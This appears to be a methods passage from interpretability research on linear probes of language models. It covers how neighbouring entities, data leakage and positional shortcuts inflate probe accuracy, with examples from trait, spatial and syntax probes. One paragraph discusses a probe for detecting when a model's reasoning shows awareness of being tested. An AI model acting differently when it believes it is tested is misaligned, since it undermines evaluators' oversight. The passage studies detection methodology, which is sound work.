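1. **Write the descriptions.** Prepare at least 20 descriptions of tall people and 20 of short people, all of the same length in tokens. Short is a better contrast than cool, because both sets can mention the same things, such as doorways, shelves and trousers. No description should contain the word "tall" or "short". Each should end with the same neutral sentence, and the researcher reads the vector at its full stop, at a layer chosen beforehand on other prompts.

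2. **Randomise everything.** For each of 300 prompts, draw eight names, put them in a random order and toss a coin for each character's trait. Choosing exactly four tall characters would be slightly worse, because the first seven traits would then determine the eighth, and a trace of earlier characters in a vector would help to predict the trait of a later one.

3. **Reassign the traits.** Make a second version of each prompt with the same names in the same order but new coin tosses and descriptions. On average, 14 of the 28 pairs will share a trait in one version but not in the other. For each of these pairs, subtract the cosine when the traits differ from the cosine when they match, then average the results for each prompt. Anything that nearness adds equally in both versions cancels out.

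4. **Compare across prompts.** Take characters at the same place in the lists of different prompts, subtract the average vector for that place, and test whether two tall or two short characters are more alike than a tall one and a short one. These characters have no text in common except the template and any descriptions that both prompts happen to use, so leave out pairs whose own descriptions are identical. This step needs no new runs of the model. Running each description in a prompt of its own provides a further check.

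5. **Check for leaks.** Repeat the analysis with the vectors at the characters' names. The model hasn't yet read the description at that point, so sharing a trait should make no difference on average. A clear gap there would mean that the names or the order predict the traits.

6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Resample whole prompts, with both versions together, and compare the result with the gaps from new random coin tosses for the labels.

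If the model represents tallness similarly for different characters, pairs that share the trait should be more alike than pairs that don't, both within a prompt and across prompts. If they are more alike only within prompts, that would need another explanation. For example, when the model processes the description of a second tall character, it might attend more strongly to the first description and copy more from it. The shared trait would then increase similarity only by changing what the model copies. A reasonable test would be to block attention between the two descriptions, with a control for any damage that blocking attention causes.

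## Training probes on entities that share a prompt

A probe can learn to detect a weak copy of a neighbour's trait even when the copy barely changes the cosine similarity between entities' vectors. Suppose Bob's and David's vectors both contain tall′, the copy of the previous character's tallness, at a tenth of full strength. This adds only 0.01 to their dot product. But a probe can give that direction ten times the weight, and if there is little noise along it, the probe will detect the copy almost as well as one at full strength.

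If each character's trait is unrelated to the previous character's, tall′ doesn't help a probe for tallness. But if tall characters usually follow other tall characters, tall′ helps predict the label, so training will give it weight. Training will also give weight to a character's place in the list, or to anything that identifies the prompt, if it helps predict the label. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, warns that a probe trained to tell two sets of texts apart will use any difference between them.

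### Leakage between training and test data

Some of the vectors held out for testing a probe may be near-copies of vectors in its training data, which is a form of data leakage. Bogdan and Lindsey avoid this by training on all the vectors from 80% of their prompts and testing on all the vectors from the rest. If they had split the individual vectors 80/20 instead, then for about 99% of the test vectors, the training data would have included a vector with the same label from another full stop in the same description. The probe could then have scored well just by recognising descriptions.

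Leakage can also lower accuracy. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned in training. Each example had two versions, one with the correct answer in the passage and one with a false answer. When Yen split the 852 vectors at random between training and test sets, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When both versions of each example were kept in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

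The two versions are nearly identical apart from the answer, so their vectors are nearly identical too, but their labels are opposite. A probe that memorises one version's label in training will therefore mislabel the other. The effect is easy to see at layer 8 because the vectors there contain little usable information about the contradiction. At the best layer, accuracy was about 0.88 with the pairs kept together.

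*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports leakage that lowered one probe's accuracy and raised another's. The first probe judged single replies, each from a pair in which people had preferred one reply to the other, so the two had opposite labels. With a random split, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data, and the probe scored 21.75%. A probe that repeated the partner's label for those replies and guessed on the rest would score 13%. The second probe used the difference between the two replies' vectors and scored 84.5%. The data contained each difference twice, once with its sign and label reversed, and a probe of this design that gets one version right automatically gets the other right.

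The direction of the error depends on whether vectors from the same prompt tend to have the same label. If a study records one vector per character and decides each trait by coin toss, recognising the prompt shouldn't help on average. If every prompt has exactly four tall and four cool characters, four of the seven others in a character's prompt have the opposite trait, so recognising the prompt lowers accuracy. If half the prompts describe basketball teams with six tall characters out of eight, and the other half describe groups with two, recognising the prompt and guessing its more common trait gives 75% accuracy.

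Splitting training and test data by prompt isn't always enough. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), several questions concerned the same scientist. One kind of hallucination probe was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On Mistral, it scored 0.681 when all questions about a person stayed together and 0.867 when the researchers split the questions at random. On Llama, its scores were 0.765 and 0.904, but another method rose only from 0.908 to 0.917 on the same questions.

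Information can leak between training and test data even when probes are trained on single words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to sort the words in a model's vocabulary into categories, and 37% of the positive test words had another form of the same word in the training data. Keeping all forms of a word in the same split lowered median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841. For one category, accuracy fell to chance level, 0.500.

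Character descriptions should also differ between the training and test prompts. Bogdan and Lindsey's 10,000 prompts contain 80,000 descriptions drawn from a pool of texts. If the same description appears in both sets, a probe can succeed by detecting its wording rather than the trait. The probe would still be detecting information about the character, including any copies of that information, but its success would be weaker evidence that the model represents traits in general. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) takes a similar precaution by keeping sentences with the same template context in the same set, along with pairs that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman".

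Grouping doesn't always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which tests probes for errors in worked solutions, grouping all variants of a problem changed the score by at most 0.003 in each of five models. But the probes were almost perfect with or without grouping, so leakage could have raised their scores only slightly. Grouping takes almost no extra work, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will change the result.

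### Correlations that a split by prompt leaves in place

Splitting by prompt prevents a probe from recognising a particular prompt, but the probe can still use a pattern that all the prompts share. Suppose every training prompt lists four tall characters and then four cool ones. The table shows how three hypothetical probes, each trained to read only one thing, would score on new lists. The scores cover the second to eighth characters because the first has no predecessor.

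| Order of the test lists | Reads the character's own trait | Reads the previous character's trait | Reads the place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tall, then four cool | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Four cool, then four tall | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Alternating, starting with tall | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| A coin toss for each character | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If new prompts list the characters in the same order as the training prompts, a probe that detects the trait will score the same as one that detects position in the list. Reversing the two groups lowers the score of a probe that relies on position, and alternating the traits lowers the score of one that relies on the previous character. An actual probe will probably use a mixture of these signals, so its scores will fall between those of probes that use only one.

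If a coin toss decides each character's trait in the training prompts, a probe gains no accuracy from either shortcut. If each prompt instead had exactly four tall and four cool characters in random order, a probe could score 57% by guessing the opposite of the previous character's trait.

### Probes for where objects are

Probes for described locations have a similar problem, because the objects share a sentence and that sentence contains the answer. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sentences such as "The cup is above the table", mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The probes used the vector at the last token before the full stop, and they identified the spatial relation almost perfectly at all three layers in the paper's results table.

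The design rules out several shortcuts. The sentences combine about 60 objects with six relations, and every pair of objects in the training set appears in both orders with every relation. A probe that used only the objects and their order would therefore identify the relation correctly one time in six. The test sentences also use objects that don't appear in training.

Sentence length carries some information about the relation, because "to the left of" has more words than "above". If each object's name is one token, the last object is the sixth token in sentences with "above", "below" or "behind", the eighth with "in front of", and the ninth with "to the left of" or "to the right of". A probe that used only this position could score 50%, but it couldn't reach near-perfect accuracy, because the position is the same for "above" and "below".

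The more important alternative explanation is that the probe reads the relation word itself. In "The cup is above the table", attention only has to move information about "above" two tokens to reach "table". A probe that read this copy would score perfectly even if the model had no representation of space. Tehenan and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the relation word, and none with shuffled labels. They rely instead on comparing linear with non-linear probes, testing the probes on new objects, examining the directions the probes found, and intervening on the model.

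They argue that the directions form a spatial map in which opposite relations point in opposite directions. On their measure of this opposition, where 1 is the maximum, left and right scored 0.96 at layer 24, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After projection onto three principal components, all three pairs scored above 0.97.

A probe that detects words might also produce the scores seen before projection. "To the left of" and "to the right of" differ by one word, so their vectors are probably similar, and a probe can separate similar vectors only by giving them nearly opposite weights. "In front of" and "behind" share no words, so a probe can separate them with weights that are less opposed. This explanation is an inference that the paper doesn't test.

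For the intervention, the team added a relation's direction to the last token's vector and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 trials. It did so every time for above, below and left, but in only 5% of trials for behind. The directions can therefore affect the answer, but a direction that represents only the word "above", not the spatial relation, could also produce that answer. A question with a different answer word, such as which object is higher, would be more informative.

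Swapping the objects would also help. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares phrases such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", which use the same words for different scenes. In the vision-language models it tested, the relation could be read from the vector at the relation word but didn't carry over into the vector for the whole phrase. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) makes similar swaps and checks whether the model's answers flip. For a probe, the label could be whether the cup is the higher object. A probe that reads only "above" would then give the same answer for "The cup is above the table" and "The table is above the cup".

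The token position a probe reads from also matters. Tehenan and colleagues report that the first object's vectors cluster by location. Since "above" comes after "cup", the location information must come from a later token or a second mention. A vector from a later token may represent the whole sentence as much as the cup. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds something similar in images, where probes can read objects' order from the background around them.

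### Nearness in probes for syntax

The best evidence that distance in a text affects a probe's results comes from structural probes, which are used to recover the grammatical dependencies between words in a sentence. A structural probe learns a projection that places grammatically related words close together, then links nearby words into a tree. If neighbour mixing gives adjacent words similar representations, the probe may link them whether or not they are related.

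Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained such probes on newspaper sentences and five models, including BERT and GPT-J-6B. In every model, the share of correct links fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. A regression over 42 grammatical relations in BERT implies that doubling the typical distance between two related words lowers the share of links the probe recovers by about 17 percentage points, other things being equal. The probe also recovered a smaller share of links in relations with more varied head words.

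The regression doesn't show that distance is the cause. Relations between distant words often connect whole clauses, which may be harder to represent at any distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) gets closer to a direct test by using controlled sentences. It finds that a distracting noun next to the main verb is enough to make the probe build the wrong tree. In a sentence like "The author near the doors smiles", the probe might link "doors" to "smiles".

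A probe may rely on nearness partly because most related words in its training data are adjacent. It can learn to predict grammatical relations from nearness even if the model also represents the grammar itself. Similarly, a probe trained to identify friends in stories where friends always appear together could instead learn to identify characters who are mentioned close together.

### Features with the wrong label

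Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means. They usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look at the words around the point of activation. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that this may mislabel features that encode the previous entity.

Suppose a feature is active whenever the previous character was tall. It might activate most strongly on "Bob is cool", "David is brave" and "Elaine is organized", each after a sentence about a tall character. A person or model that sees only these short excerpts might label the feature "positive personality traits". In lists that put tall characters together, the current character would usually be tall too, so the label "tall" would look right. Bogdan and Lindsey raise this as a risk but don't report a mislabelled feature.

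Longer excerpts would help, but editing the text is a more reliable test. The researcher changes Alice's trait while keeping Bob's sentence the same, then does the reverse. A feature for the current character's trait should respond mainly when Bob's trait changes, and a feature for the previous character's trait mainly when Alice's does. The same test works for a probe. If its score at the full stop ending Bob's sentence moves by 4 when his trait changes and by 1 when Alice's does, her trait has a quarter of the effect that his does. The test doesn't distinguish a copy of Alice's trait from a real change in how the model represents Bob, who might seem shorter after a description of someone very tall.

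### Checking what a probe reads

**Predicting the neighbour's trait.** A second probe can try to predict the previous character's trait from the same vector. If it succeeds, the information was available to the first probe, which may not have used it. The first probe's mistakes are better evidence of whether it did. With 15 equally common traits, when the two characters' traits differ, about one mistake in 14 should match the previous character's trait by chance. A much higher rate suggests that the probe is using information about the previous character.

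The next character's trait is a useful control. Later text can't affect the current character's vector, so a probe that predicts the next character's trait from that vector better than chance must be using a pattern in the prompts or leaked data.

A probe can be tested on prompts built differently from those it was trained on. High accuracy on lists where traits are assigned at random rules out the previous character's trait and the position in the list as the main explanation for the probe's accuracy. High accuracy on prompts with a single character shows that the probe works without other characters in the prompt. Low accuracy on single-character prompts is harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on neighbouring characters, or it may fail because vectors in short prompts differ in other ways from those it was trained on.

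As a baseline for the probe, a researcher can train a classifier that knows only each character's place in the list. It should have a separate input for each place, because a classifier that gets the place as a single number can't learn an alternating pattern. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the vectors contain the trait. They may still contain it, but the test lists can't show this.

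A classifier that sees only the words can be an equally useful baseline. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem had trained to detect when a model's written reasoning shows awareness of being tested. The probe's original accuracy was 95.1%, but a classifier that only counted words in the same sentences reached 96.5%. The split also leaked, since 676 of the 1,370 test examples had a partner in the training data. The word counter still reached 96.0% after *PRISM* removed duplicates and kept each pair on the same side of the split, so the leaks didn't explain its success.

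Subtracting the simpler classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable test for a representation, because the difference also depends on how many inputs the simpler classifier has. Braun simulated a case where the vectors contained nothing beyond the surface differences. A test based on the subtraction gave a false positive 3% of the time when the simpler classifier had 96 inputs and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The classifier with 1,200 inputs had too many weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell and the probe's advantage appeared to grow. By the same reasoning, subtracting the accuracy of a word-counting classifier with thousands of inputs could create a false effect, while subtracting the accuracy of one with only eight list places as inputs is more likely to hide a real effect.

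**Comparing a probe with random directions** matters most when a probe trained on one kind of text seems to work on another. Yen applied the probe for contradictions to 170 new statements, in which the model had either copied a false year or corrected it. The probe's AUROC in the last layer was 0.98, but 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same statements, so an arbitrary direction can also score high. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only in the last layer, and only with two of the three ways of drawing them.

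A researcher can test a probe by adding its direction to Bob's vector and checking whether the model starts to describe him as tall. If it does, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, some part of the direction affects the answer. But a probe trained on grouped lists may have learned a mixture of "Bob is tall" and "the character before Bob was tall". The first part could change the answer about Bob even if the second accounted for much of the probe's accuracy. It therefore helps to ask the model about Bob's neighbours too, for instance whether his trait conflicts with that of the character before him.

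A failed intervention doesn't show that the information is missing. In Bogdan and Lindsey's conflict test, changing the stored trait of the previous character affected Qwen3-32B's answers. But when asked to recite the whole list, models repeated the original traits despite steering with the same kind of direction.
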